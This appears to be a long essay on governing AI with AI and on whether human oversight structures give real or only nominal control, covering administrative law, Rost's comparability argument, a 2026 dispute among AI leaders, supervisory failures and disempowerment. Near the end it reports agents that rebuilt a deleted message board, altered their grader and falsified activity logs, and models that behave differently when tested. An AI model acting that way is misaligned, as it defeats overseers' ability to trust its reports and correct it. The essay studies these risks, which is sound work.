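Speed is another reason to use AI to govern AI. Amodei (2026), in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, writes that AI can change completely in the years Congress may need to pass a law. Marino and Lane (2026), in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, argue that companies will comply quickly enough only if algorithms keep checking and correcting an AI system throughout its life. *Who judges the judges?* (2026) likewise proposes measuring compliance continuously while the system runs, instead of judging it by a single audit.

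The third reason is expertise. Governing consists largely of research, analysis and writing, and AI models can do all three. In *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, Caputo (2025) thinks that everyone who works in AI governance probably already uses chatbots, at least for research and editing, and that AI may one day design institutions that work better than those people design.

Companies will also delegate compliance work to AI. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* expects future AI systems to do many compliance tasks cheaply and with little supervision. A regulator that relied on human readers could then receive far more paperwork than they could read.

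### Assisting, deciding and having the last word

How much control people give up depends on what they let the AI do.

| Role of the AI | What it does with a safety report | What people still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| It assists | Summarises the report and lists missing tests | Weigh the evidence and decide |
| It decides, subject to review | Passes or rejects the report, but an official can reverse the decision | Notice a wrong decision in time to reverse it |
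| It has final authority | Passes or rejects the report, and nobody can reverse the decision | Live with the result |

An arrangement can move down this table without anyone changing the rules. If an official signs 40 AI recommendations a day, the AI is formally an assistant but in practice makes the decisions. If nobody has the time or knowledge to reverse those decisions, the AI has something close to final authority.

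### Caputo's lessons from administrative law

Caputo, a researcher at Oxford, points out that governments have long delegated power to bodies they don't fully understand. Legislatures lack the expertise to regulate medicines or aircraft, so they create agencies to do it. The agencies then know more than the legislators and courts that oversee them, and may drift from their purpose because of industry influence or internal pressures. Administrative law lets agencies use their expertise while limiting that drift. Caputo draws his lessons from American administrative law.

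The first rules concern when to delegate. An agency's greater competence can be a good reason to delegate to it, but Congress must give the agency a specific task and an "intelligible principle" to follow, a requirement dating to a 1928 Supreme Court case. On questions of major importance, Congress must say extremely clearly that it is delegating the power.

Other rules limit what an agency may decide. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that courts should no longer defer to agencies' interpretations of the laws that empower them, because deference gave agencies too much autonomy. By the same reasoning, an AI system shouldn't settle disputes about the extent of its own powers. Caputo suggests that some matters, such as critical risk thresholds and the military use of autonomous AI, may need to be decided by people, or by AI under close human instruction and oversight.

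Procedures help overseers who can't judge the substance of a decision. A court can check whether an agency gave reasons, considered all the evidence and stated its true reasons instead of inventing better ones afterwards. In a 1983 case that Caputo cites, the Supreme Court overturned an agency's decision to drop a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts. One reason was that the agency had never considered requiring airbags alone, which the judges could see without expertise in car engineering.

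Agencies must take public comments on proposed rules, which also gives the process more legitimacy and brings in local knowledge. Caputo wants AI systems that take part in governance to consider and answer human input in a similar way. He thinks tools for examining a model's internal workings or written reasoning may eventually reveal more about its motives than a court can learn about an official's.

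Caputo would consider letting an AI propose the level of risk at which a company must run a full safety evaluation, with an accountable person accepting or rejecting the proposal. He would also consider letting an AI decide where a company's testers look for faults, as long as a person approves large shifts. He calls the analysis preliminary and says administrative law doesn't fit every problem in AI governance.

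### An AI that reviews safety reports

Marino and colleagues tested a narrow version of this task. They had a language model write 120 excerpts of technical documentation for fictional high-risk systems and deliberately break a provision of the AI Act in many of them. Three people with legal training and ten other models then scored each excerpt from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to comply.

The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored within one point of the experts' median on all but seven excerpts. The weakest, o3 mini, was more lenient than the experts on 54% of excerpts and stricter on 2%. Telling another model to be harsh made it less lenient, but its scores then matched the experts' less closely overall.

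These models are old, and newer ones would probably do better. But the experts agreed only moderately, so a model could match their median score and still be wrong. Two experts gave one credit-scoring document a 5, and the third gave it a 1. The models also saw only the documents. An AI that read only Anthropic's public risk report would have missed the withheld examples that worried METR's reviewers.

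Caputo's rules could give the regulator's AI a mandate like this:

| Rule | How the regulator could apply it |
|---|---|
| An intelligible principle | "List every claim that a risk is low and has no test result behind it", not "Decide which companies are safe" |
| Questions reserved for people | People set the acceptable level of risk, and only they can approve or block a release |
| Reasons based on the whole record | The AI cites a passage for each finding and lists the evidence against it |
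| True reasons | Staff alter the cited passage in a copy of the report; if the finding stays the same, the stated reason was probably not the real one |
| Public participation | Researchers, companies and people at risk can comment on the AI's instructions before it starts |
| No power to extend its own mandate | Staff decide whether a new kind of report is within its remit |

Suppose the AI flags 400 of the 4,000 reports and passes the rest. Officials could fully check all 400, plus a random 100 of those it passed, in 1,250 working days. That would take about six people instead of 45. If 5% of the passed reports had serious faults, officials would probably find about five of them in the sample, and the chance of finding none would be under 1%.

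The random sample is essential because nobody is likely to report the AI's lenient mistakes. A company will appeal if the AI wrongly flags its report but has no reason to complain if the AI wrongly passes it.

Companies could also run their drafts through the same model until it stopped finding faults. If one model wrote the report and a copy reviewed it, the two would tend to miss the same things. A regulator that used Claude to review Anthropic's reports would depend on the company it was supervising. The regulator could use another developer's model and keep some of its checks secret, although rival developers have their own interests.

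Someone must also choose the system and approve its design. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* argues that if a few AI systems did nearly all the work of whole departments, their design would matter at least as much as who heads those departments. The Senate already confirms department heads, so the paper proposes requiring Congress to approve the systems too.

### Rost's objection: the minds must be comparable

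Procedures work in administrative law because a judge can usually follow an agency's written reasons. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that theories of governance take this for granted by assuming "cognitive comparability", a rough parity between the minds of those who govern and those they govern.

To test the assumption, Rost imagines an AI far more capable than any person or institution at much of the work of government. The AI has a limited role, such as checking whether countries comply with a treaty. Human institutions keep every other power. They can suspend or end the AI's role, which continues only if they periodically renew it. Rost also assumes that the AI at least tries to fulfil its mandate, so the problems would remain even if developers had made it reasonably well-behaved.

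Rost assesses the arrangement on six dimensions, each of which is a necessary condition for acceptable authority.

| Dimension | Existing example | Problem with a far more capable AI |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy: citizens can assess the reasons for decisions | Judges may consult the COMPAS risk score, but it may not determine the sentence | Nobody can follow its reasoning |
| Accountability: it must explain itself and face consequences | Central banks publish minutes and testify, and politicians can replace their leaders | Overseers can't judge its explanations, and it may evade penalties |
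| Corrigibility: people can correct it or shut it down | Roman dictators held office for at most six months | It would have to accept limits that it could escape |
| Non-domination: people can effectively contest its power | Courts, the European Parliament and member states check the European Commission | It could interfere at will, even if it never did |
| Subsidiarity: it acts only where lower levels of government can't | National parliaments can object to draft EU laws | It does almost everything better, so its remit keeps growing |
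| Resilience: government survives if it fails | Regulators added layers of supervision after the 2008 financial crisis | Everyone depends on a single system |

The existing examples work imperfectly too. In 2012, twelve national parliaments objected to a draft EU law on collective action by workers. The European Commission withdrew the draft, but said it did so because the law lacked support among governments. The Commission could legally have gone ahead despite the parliaments' objections.

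Rost calls the problems with accountability and corrigibility contingent, because better technology might solve them. The other four problems are structural, meaning they would arise in any version of the arrangement and get worse as the AI became more capable.

### Two failures that better design might repair

The AI's responsibilities could grow even if it never seized power. Legislatures impressed by its work on treaties might vote to give it authority over trade and then migration. In a pandemic or a financial crisis, it might exceed its mandate, and politicians might approve this afterwards because it had worked. Most problems span more than one policy area, so the AI could also find good reasons to expand from one area into the next.

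Each route needs a different safeguard. A constitution could make it difficult to delegate new powers to an AI system, governments could agree on emergency rules in advance, and an independent court could decide the limits of the system's mandate. All three safeguards would have to work at the same time, even though the system could often show that overriding them would do some good.

Rost suggests that several AI systems could check one another so that not everything depends on a single system. These problems are difficult, but designers of institutions have experience with similar ones.

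### Two failures that may need new theory

Public reason is the principle, associated with the philosopher John Rawls, that those who hold political power must justify its use with reasons that all reasonable citizens could assess and accept. Rost separates two ways a decision can fall short of it. An opaque decision has reasons that people can't see, as when the developer of COMPAS kept its method secret. Disclosure or better tools can fix that. An incomprehensible decision would remain beyond human understanding even if people could inspect every step. A diligent reader can follow even a 200-page court judgment, because the judge and the reader think in basically the same way.

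Non-domination comes from the philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that people are unfree if someone has an uncontrolled capacity to interfere with them arbitrarily. A tenant whose landlord could evict her at any moment without giving a reason is unfree in this sense, even if he never does it. The usual remedy is to reform the institution, for example with a law that protects tenants. Rost argues that it is unclear what to reform when the power comes from an AI's greater ability. People could keep a legal right to override the AI and still be unable to exercise it.

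Rost doesn't think Rawls and Pettit were wrong, only that they never had to consider rulers whose minds differed so much from those of the people they ruled. New theory would have to explain what counts as a justification, or as contesting a decision, when the difference is that large.

### Why independent checks could fail together

A central bank may explain its reasoning badly, but legislators can still question its governor, see whether prices are rising and appoint someone else, so weakness in one check leaves the others intact. Under Rost's hypothetical AI, legitimacy, accountability and non-domination would all depend on whether the overseers could independently evaluate what it did, so all three would weaken together if the overseers lost that ability.

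An invented calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose three checks each miss a serious abuse with probability *m* when the overseers understand the AI's decision. With probability *q*, they don't understand it, and every check fails. The chance that all three miss the abuse is

*q* + (1 − *q*)*m*³

If three checks each independently miss 20% of abuses and the overseers always understand the decision, all three miss an abuse only 0.8% of the time. If the overseers fail to understand one decision in ten, and every check misses the abuses in those decisions, that rises to 10.7%. Adding a fourth or fifth check of the same kind would barely help, because it would also miss abuses in the 10% of decisions that the overseers don't understand.

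### Does the argument apply to less powerful AI?

Rost's hypothetical AI surpasses people across most of government. An AI that surpassed them only in some areas would be more like a central bank, and people could use their own strengths to check it. People can also often check an answer they couldn't have found. *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026) describes frontier AI systems finding critical security flaws in core parts of the internet. An engineer who would never have spotted such a flaw can confirm it by running the attack on a test copy of the system.

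Officials can check an AI's claim that it found a problem more easily than its claim that there are none. If a regulator's AI reports that page 40 of a safety report lacks a test result, an official can check in a minute. But if it reports that 300 pages contain no serious problem, the official has to read them or trust the AI.

The same point weakens Rost's claim that an AI that had to reason in ways people can follow would lose the advantage that made it worth using. That would be true if the advantage came from kinds of thought that people can't follow. But some of it may come from reading far more than a person could and trying millions of options, and the AI could still give reasons for its conclusions that people can follow. Rost concedes that better tools might solve the failure of public reason if the AI's reasoning turns out to be opaque rather than incomprehensible.

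People might also judge an AI by its track record. The philosopher Joseph Raz argued that an authority is legitimate if following it helps people do what they already have reason to do. A patient can rely on a good doctor this way without understanding the chemistry. Rost considers this the most promising route to legitimacy, but warns that a very capable AI could influence the measures people use to judge it, and change the world so much that nobody could tell what would have happened without it.

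A track record is also useful only if it includes enough decisions with known outcomes. To be 95% confident that an AI makes a certain mistake less than once in 1,000 decisions, people need to see about 3,000 decisions without that mistake. A regulator with 4,000 reports a year could collect that evidence, provided it found out which reports were faulty. If the AI made 30 decisions a year on whether to halt a frontier training run, collecting the evidence would take a century. Even an excellent record wouldn't settle who should rule. Rost draws on the philosopher David Estlund, who argues that knowing best does not by itself give anyone the right to be in charge.

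Checking one AI with another helps in some cases. Rost examined only a single AI and says that using several could change the results, especially for resilience and non-domination. Two systems from different developers might each be able to block a decision, which would leave the existing policy in place until people resolved the disagreement. But those people might not understand the arguments they had to judge between, and if the systems agreed, people might not notice that both were wrong. Citizens would also still be subject to decisions based on reasoning they couldn't follow.

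Another objection is that Rost's argument is circular, because it takes standards from democratic theory that require citizens to understand their rulers and applies them to a ruler defined as beyond their understanding. Rost replies that the framework gives varied results for existing institutions, so it isn't designed to reject everything. This is only partly convincing, since people could understand all those institutions. The finding about public reason follows almost directly from the definition. The accounts of how an AI's remit would grow and how checks would fail together add more to what the definition already implies. Rost argues that the account of checks failing together applies wherever AI capabilities grow faster than people's tools for understanding them.

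### The dispute of November 2026

AI companies' leaders have argued publicly over whether people should hand decisions to superintelligent AI. In a lecture at Harvard in October, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, attacked what he called the industry's "silent consensus". The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports that he described a widespread belief that AI will take increasing control of companies and governing bodies. He said people hold this belief because they think the change is inevitable, not because they think it is good. He admitted that he might be wrong if companies run by AI begin to beat human competitors. Ball published the lecture on OpenAI's website on 18 November as his personal view.

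In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Axios, 25 November), Mills (2026) reported that, according to people familiar with internal discussions, some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. The argument is that once AI can prevent disasters or cure diseases better than anyone, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical.

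Mills also collected earlier remarks by Amodei. In February 2026 he said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. In a 2024 essay he suggested that AI systems might one day distribute resources according to what the systems thought made sense to reward in people, perhaps based on human values. *All Watched Over* (2026), an essay from July, objects that this would make the AI systems parents and people their children, though it notes that Amodei expressed deep uncertainty. Amodei also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

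Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea" but had a "mixed" view of letting it complete tasks such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He accepted that society may need to limit AI that builds more powerful AI, and may have to slow or stop some uses of AI to protect jobs. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

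Other leaders stated their positions as follows:

- **Sam Altman of OpenAI** also called a gradual handover of society's future to AI a "terrible idea", and said people must remain in control, as Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reports.
- **Alexandr Wang of Meta** wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI".
- **Elon Musk** repeated his view that people will be "like pet Labradors" beside superintelligence, although he has backed technology to connect human brains with computers.
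- **Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft** sided with Amodei in criticising slogans about human control.

Amodei's main complaint about his rivals was their slogans. Mills's *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (2026) quotes him accusing unnamed executives of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning" because they praised human control without making different products. Axios stood by its original report. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic chief says claims that he wants humans to ‘surrender’ to AI* (2026) notes that Amodei did not address his earlier remarks. Those remarks don't clearly contradict his denial, since handing AI a safety-critical task is different from handing it a government. However, the 2024 passage on distributing resources is harder to describe as just a task.

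In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, Lovely (2026) argues more broadly that a company can't claim to favour democratic control of AI while building machines that replace people, because nobody voted for companies to do that. This criticism applies equally to Anthropic's rivals.

Amodei's distinction between governing society and completing a task is useful for cars and cancer drugs, but much of government consists of tasks. Reviewing a safety report and stopping a benefit payment are both tasks, yet both use public power over someone. Altman, Wang and Amodei all reject giving AI final authority over society, but they have not said publicly how many decisions AI may make that an official could legally reverse but almost never would.

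## Do these structures secure control or only its appearance?

An official who is allowed to reverse an AI system's decisions but never does has only formal control. The same is true of a board that never refuses a release or a regulator that never uses its powers. Dividing authority, fitting oversight to its setting, requiring explanations and consulting the public all add people and procedures, but critics give several reasons to doubt that these change what AI systems do.

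### Decoupling

Organisations often adopt rules and departments that have little effect on their work. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, explained that organisations gain legitimacy, money and some protection against charges of negligence by having structures that society regards as proper, whether or not those structures help with the work. When the structures conflict with the work or with one another, organisations keep them for show and do the work without following them. This separation of formal rules from practice is called decoupling.

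An organisation can appear to control its work without doing so. Managers delegate the work to professionals and stop looking at it closely. Goals become vague, so that a hospital aims to treat patients but not necessarily to cure them. The organisation avoids collecting data on results, and inspections become formalities. Everyone assumes that everyone else is competent and acting in good faith.

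The benefits office could decouple its formal review process from actual control over the decisions. It could truthfully report that a human had reviewed all 1,000 flagged claims, but never recheck the signed files, because a recheck would show that hundreds of honest claimants were losing their payments.

New York City requires employers who use automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (DLA Piper, 2026) describes a review by state auditors of how the city enforced this law. The city's agency had found one problem in 32 published bias audits, while the state auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same 32. The agency had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, and three-quarters of the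 auditors' test calls to the city hotline never reached the agency. The 17 potential problems show that the agency's reviews were a poor check, though they don't prove that any employer discriminated.

Meyer and Rowan's theory also suggests inspection as a remedy. They expected decoupling where results are hard to judge. Customers and governments can inspect a car, so carmakers have less room for ceremony than schools do. A competent person can likewise reopen the file on a stopped benefit payment and see whether the decision was right. In New York, outside inspectors exposed the weak reviews, and the agency accepted most of their recommendations.

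However, organisations have a reason to avoid such inspections. Meyer and Rowan noticed that American federal authorities usually evaluated programmes they only partly controlled, and seldom those they ran themselves. The city should therefore let someone outside the benefits office choose which files to recheck and publish the result.

### Can more rules mean less power?

*The Governance Inversion Hypothesis* (Frimpong, 2026) makes the stronger claim that adding rules and committees can reduce an organisation's power over its AI, and describes four ways this could happen.

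- Several departments share authority until none of them can act alone.
- Ethics boards and policies multiply, but they can't stop anything.
- The organisation meets its new obligations with outside tools and models, so it answers for systems it can't inspect or change.
- Each approval adds delay, and people with overlapping duties wait for one another.

Suppose five bodies must approve any suspension of the fraud software, one after another, and each takes four working days. Approval would take about a month, during which about 485 more honest claimants would lose their payments.

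In *Where Are the AI Governance Roles?* (2026), Frimpong and Botchey surveyed managers at 351 organisations, 285 of whom answered a question about the authority of their organisation's most senior AI governance role.

| Authority of the most senior role | Organisations |
|---|---|
| Can approve or veto AI systems | 58 |
| Advisory but influential | 113 |
| Limited to documentation and compliance | 56 |
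| Symbolic | 39 |
| Not sure | 19 |

Only about one in five could veto a system. On a separate question, 79 of 282 respondents did not know whom the role reported to, although the survey was aimed at senior people who should have known. The sample was not representative, since the researchers picked organisations visibly active in AI and asked respondents to pass the survey on.

These figures fit decoupling, but they can't show that rules reduce power, because the one-off survey did not follow organisations as regulation grew. Under Frimpong's hypothesis, regulation should produce more formal roles, but 40.8% of the North American organisations had a "responsible AI lead", compared with 27.5% in Europe, which has the stricter AI law. Frimpong presents the hypothesis as a starting point for research and does not oppose regulation.

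The delay in the example also comes from requiring all five bodies to agree. If any one of them could suspend the software for a few days, a suspension would probably come sooner with five bodies than with one. Frimpong's advice to concentrate veto power is therefore compatible with divided authority, as long as each body that holds a veto can use it without waiting for the others.

### When supervisors fail

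Credit Suisse collapsed in March 2023 under a supervisor it could neither choose nor dismiss. From 2012, the Swiss financial regulator FINMA conducted 43 preliminary investigations of the bank, issued nine reprimands, filed 16 criminal charges and completed 11 enforcement proceedings against it (FINMA, 2023). Between 2018 and 2022, it also carried out 108 on-site reviews, recorded 382 points requiring action and classed 113 of them as high-risk or critical. In its full report, FINMA wrote that the figures illustrate "the limitations of even intensive supervision".

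Accounts differ on whether FINMA could have done more. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that it never used its strongest power. FINMA said in its report that it "exhausted its options and legal powers", according to Investment Executive's *A series of unfortunate events doomed Credit Suisse*. FINMA (2024) adds that, unlike its foreign counterparts, it could not impose fines or intervene early. Both accounts could be right if taking away the bank's licence, FINMA's strongest power, would have done too much damage to be a realistic option.

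A parliamentary inquiry put most of the blame for the Credit Suisse crisis on the bank, whose leaders had defied numerous interventions, and did not find that misconduct by the authorities had caused the crisis. But it also criticised FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, for relaxing the bank's capital requirements (Swiss Parliament, *Lessons from the Credit Suisse Crisis*, 2024). Bloomberg reports that this 2017 concession, although lawful, obscured the bank's true state and prevented timely correction.

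A team of evaluators inside an AI company could likewise record hundreds of findings to no effect if the company knew it could ignore them without consequences. The evaluators would need to be able to impose penalties milder than a complete halt, and outsiders would need to see any exemptions they granted. The FINMA case can't show that supervision is useless, because nobody knows how many failures FINMA prevented at other banks.

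Oversight of the Boeing 737 MAX had a different weakness. Rosenbacke and colleagues recall that the American regulator let the manufacturer check its own aircraft, and two crashes killed 346 people. After the second crash, in March 2019, China and the European Union grounded the aircraft before the United States did, so it helped that several authorities could act separately. But regulators rely on manufacturers because the manufacturers' engineers know the aircraft best, and evaluators of AI depend on developers in the same way. An AI model is also harder to take out of use than an aircraft, because people can keep using copies after the developer withdraws it.

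Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron, had a financial motive to be lenient. In 2000 Enron paid it about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. Andersen approved accounts that hid Enron's debts, and both firms collapsed. In 2002 Congress barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit. The case is a good reason not to let AI companies pay their own evaluators, though it can't show that independent funding would be enough. Evaluators of frontier AI also lack anything comparable to the settled accounting rules that auditors use.

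NASA requires a separate team, with its own managers and budget, to check any software whose failure could endanger astronauts. Boeing's checkers had neither, and Andersen lacked separate funding. FINMA had both and still failed, so a supervisor needs usable powers as well as independence.

### When supervision works

American regulation of medical devices that use AI is a more encouraging case. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compared six arrangements for governing AI and rated this one "strong" on accountability. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews evidence before a device goes on sale, publishes summaries of its decisions and keeps a database of harmful events. It can also recall a device or withdraw its authorisation. By early 2025 it had authorised more than 1,250 such devices, about three-quarters of them for radiology.

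The rating is one researcher's judgment of the institution and does not measure how much harm the FDA prevented. Most of the devices were also narrow systems that FDA reviewers could assess, and none used generative AI. The regime is therefore weak evidence of whether anyone could review a frontier model equally well.

An institution will probably find it easier to refuse a model's release than to withdraw a model that hospitals and benefits offices already rely on. A manufacturer can't sell its device until the FDA agrees, so the manufacturer bears the cost of waiting while the evidence is incomplete. In contrast, FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, would have had to shut down a bank that millions of people and businesses depended on.

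An industry can also agree to supervise itself. Before the United States had a central bank, New York's banks ran a clearing house that examined members when rumours spread, published what it found, and suspended or expelled those that failed the examination. The members had a selfish reason to be strict, since one bank's collapse could start a run on the others. AI companies would have a similar reason if they expected one company's accident to lead to harsh laws for all of them, but a company that expected to escape the blame would not.

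### The company that stops alone

Even a company with excellent supervisors may fear that stopping will only let its rivals overtake it. Suppose two companies must each decide whether to pause a dangerous line of development. Higher numbers are better, and company A's result comes first.

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A continues** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever B does, A gets 1 more by continuing, and the same is true for B. Both therefore continue and get 1, although each would get 3 if both paused. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and countries can face it too. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that Amodei thinks the perceived need to stay ahead of China limits how far democracies can slow down. Money adds to the pressure, and they cite an estimate that Anthropic agreed to buy up to $517 billion of computing power in eleven months.

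A shared rule could change the result. If inspectors catch a company that breaks the rule with probability *p*, and the penalty costs it *F*, then pausing becomes the better choice whatever the other company does, provided that

*pF* > 1

Inspectors would have to catch more than half of all violations if the penalty were 2, but just over a fifth if it were 5.

Penalties may be unnecessary if the leaders think winning the race would also be dangerous for the winner. If continuing alone is worth 2 instead of 4, a company does best to pause if its rival pauses (3 against 2) and to continue if its rival continues (1 against 0). If it thinks the rival will pause with probability *q*, pausing is worth 3*q* on average and continuing is worth 1 + *q*, so it should pause when *q* is above one half. In this case, each company mainly needs good evidence of what the other is doing.

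Rivals have allowed such checks before, as Rosenbacke and colleagues point out. From 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union could inspect each other's missile bases. AI is harder to verify. Inspectors can count missiles, but a data centre carrying out a forbidden training run may look much like one serving customers.

Competition may also reward control in some markets. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a hospital or bank can use AI only as fast as it can defend the resulting decisions, so it will prefer a supplier that can say who checked the system and who could have stopped it. Such customers would raise the payoff for caution in the table. But the researchers concede that if customers don't ask for this information, the first company to pay for governance gets nothing in return.

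The objection also applies much less to public bodies. A benefits office that spends 30 minutes on each claim has no rival that will overtake it, so the city can't blame competition for its decision to allow only nine minutes.

### What if institutions stop needing people?

Most of these remedies assume that citizens can make governments and companies listen. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that AI could weaken this ability without any AI system rebelling. People influence institutions deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy. They also have influence because governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and companies need workers. A government that mistreats the people it needs can expect strikes, tax evasion or desertion.

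If AI did most of this work, people would lose that second kind of influence even if no law changed. The losses could also reinforce one another. Those who profited from automation could spend the money on political campaigns and media, then win rules that favoured more automation.

Suppose that residents' wages supply 80% of the city's tax revenue today, and that data centres will supply 80% in 20 years. Residents would still elect the council, and the tribunal and the citizens' assembly could still meet. But the council would have more reason to worry if the data centres' owner threatened to leave than if some residents did.

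In a published comment, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, doubted that this scenario would occur if developers could make individual AI systems do what they intended at little extra cost. People might then use AI to understand and defend their own interests. He was more worried that a few people would use AI to take power. In a follow-up essay, Kulveit answered that many such replies only move the problem elsewhere. For example, someone who expects the state to protect people from economic change still has to explain why the state would keep listening to them.

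Governments that live on oil revenue depend less on their taxpayers, and many of them are autocratic. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine use this comparison in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) to argue that AI could give the powerful less reason to invest in ordinary people. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so strong institutions may survive if people build them before the new revenue arrives. Norway is only a partial test, since most Norwegian adults still work and pay taxes.

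A later paper, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argues that handing over tasks to AI is not enough to disempower people permanently, because they may keep effective decision rights, ways to replace the AI, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. A city can check whether it still has these. For example, it could process a week's claims without the software every year and record whether that was getting harder. Such a test would detect growing dependence on the software but would not restore the residents' bargaining power.

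### Systems that nobody can stop

Every one of these designs also depends on technical control. Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal assumes working containment, monitoring and shutdown.

The OpenAI incident of 2026 shows why this is a large assumption. The company rebuilt a service its agents had been misusing and deleted the message board they had set up there. The agents built a new board within days of the evaluations restarting. They had also altered the program that graded them and falsified their activity logs. People eventually stopped them, but a supervisor who had relied on those logs would have been misled.

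Some recent models can detect when they are being tested and behave differently. According to Rost, even full access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and training logs does not solve this problem.

Publishing a model's weights also limits control, because anyone can then copy and run the model. No single company can switch off every copy, and a supervisor stationed at one company cannot oversee them all.

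The best answer to this objection is for institutions to act before control is lost. They can refuse to train, release or connect a system until someone has shown that people can stop it. For a model with open weights, the last chance to stop it is before the weights are published. Early refusals are therefore more important than emergency powers, but they depend on good tests, because a supervisor who wrongly believes that a system can be shut down may approve it.

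### Whose control?

Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its models, published in September 2026, prohibits them from resisting correction or shutdown. If developers could make a system always follow this rule, it would be under human control, but the rule doesn't specify who gives the orders. If one chief executive or president does, better control over AI could give that person more power over everyone else.

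Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). People trying to seize power have usually needed help from soldiers and officials, some of whom have refused. AI workers loyal to one leader would remove this obstacle. The paper proposes rules against AI systems helping with coups, audits for hidden loyalties, and sharing powerful capabilities among several parties.

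Their first proposal can be compatible with human control even though it requires an AI system to disobey some people, because refusing an order is different from resisting shutdown. A system could refuse to plan a coup and still let an authorised person switch it off.

Officials can also have control that the people affected lack in ordinary settings. Rost rated the ability of American institutions to correct sentencing algorithms as adequate, because courts and states have restricted or withdrawn such tools. But defendants can't inspect the algorithm or challenge it except through a general appeal, so Rost rated protection from arbitrary power as strained. Across all six arrangements, protection from arbitrary power was strained more consistently than the ability to make corrections. These are one researcher's ratings of six cases, but they show why the claim that "humans are in control"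 is incomplete unless it specifies which humans.

It is safer to give several institutions the power to stop an AI system than the power to direct it. Rome let its tribunes veto other officials' actions but did not let them run the state. Similarly, a union, a court and a regulator might each be able to suspend an AI system for a short time without being able to use it for their own ends. They could still use a veto to protect a privilege, so they should have to give reasons and face appeal. A veto also can't make anyone use AI for people's benefit, so elected governments still have to do that.

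A city can check whose control an arrangement secures by asking what would happen if the most powerful person in the city wanted to misuse the system. If the mayor ordered the benefits office to flag political opponents, the official, the provider and the tribunal would each need a way to refuse or reverse the order without the mayor's permission.

### Signs of real control

Outsiders can look for signs that distinguish real control from nominal control. Some come from the requirements Rosenbacke and colleagues set for companies, and others follow from the failures above.

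| What to check | Suggests real control | Suggests nominal control |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions changed after a challenge | Important changes, made before the decision took effect | Trivial changes, or objections recorded afterwards |
| Stops | Someone halted the system on a known date, and essential work continued | A policy says that someone could |
| Time for review | As long as trials show that reviewers need | Nine minutes for a 30-minute check |
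| Serious findings | The organisation fixes them by a deadline | The same findings return the next year |
| Outside rechecks | Outsiders find about as many faults as the overseer did | Outsiders find 17 where the overseer found one |
| The overseer's job | The people under review can't cut the overseer's pay or dismiss them | They can do both |
| Challenges by affected people | Some succeed, and the rule changes for others in the same position | Nobody knows how to make one |

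None of these signs is conclusive alone. If an overseer changes few decisions, the overseer may be passive or the original decisions may be good. A company can rehearse stopping a system under easy conditions, and a reviewer given 30 minutes can spend only five of them on the review.

Planted errors give stronger evidence, because the tester knows the right answer. The city could copy 20 old claims with wrong flags, change the names and slip them into the official's monthly pile. An official who can properly check only 192 of 1,000 claims, and picks them at random, would catch about four. An official who caught 18 would be checking the claims rather than just signing them. A frontier company could have a separate team hide a dangerous fault in a copy of a model and submit the copy for release. The company could then measure how long it took for someone to find the fault and block the release.
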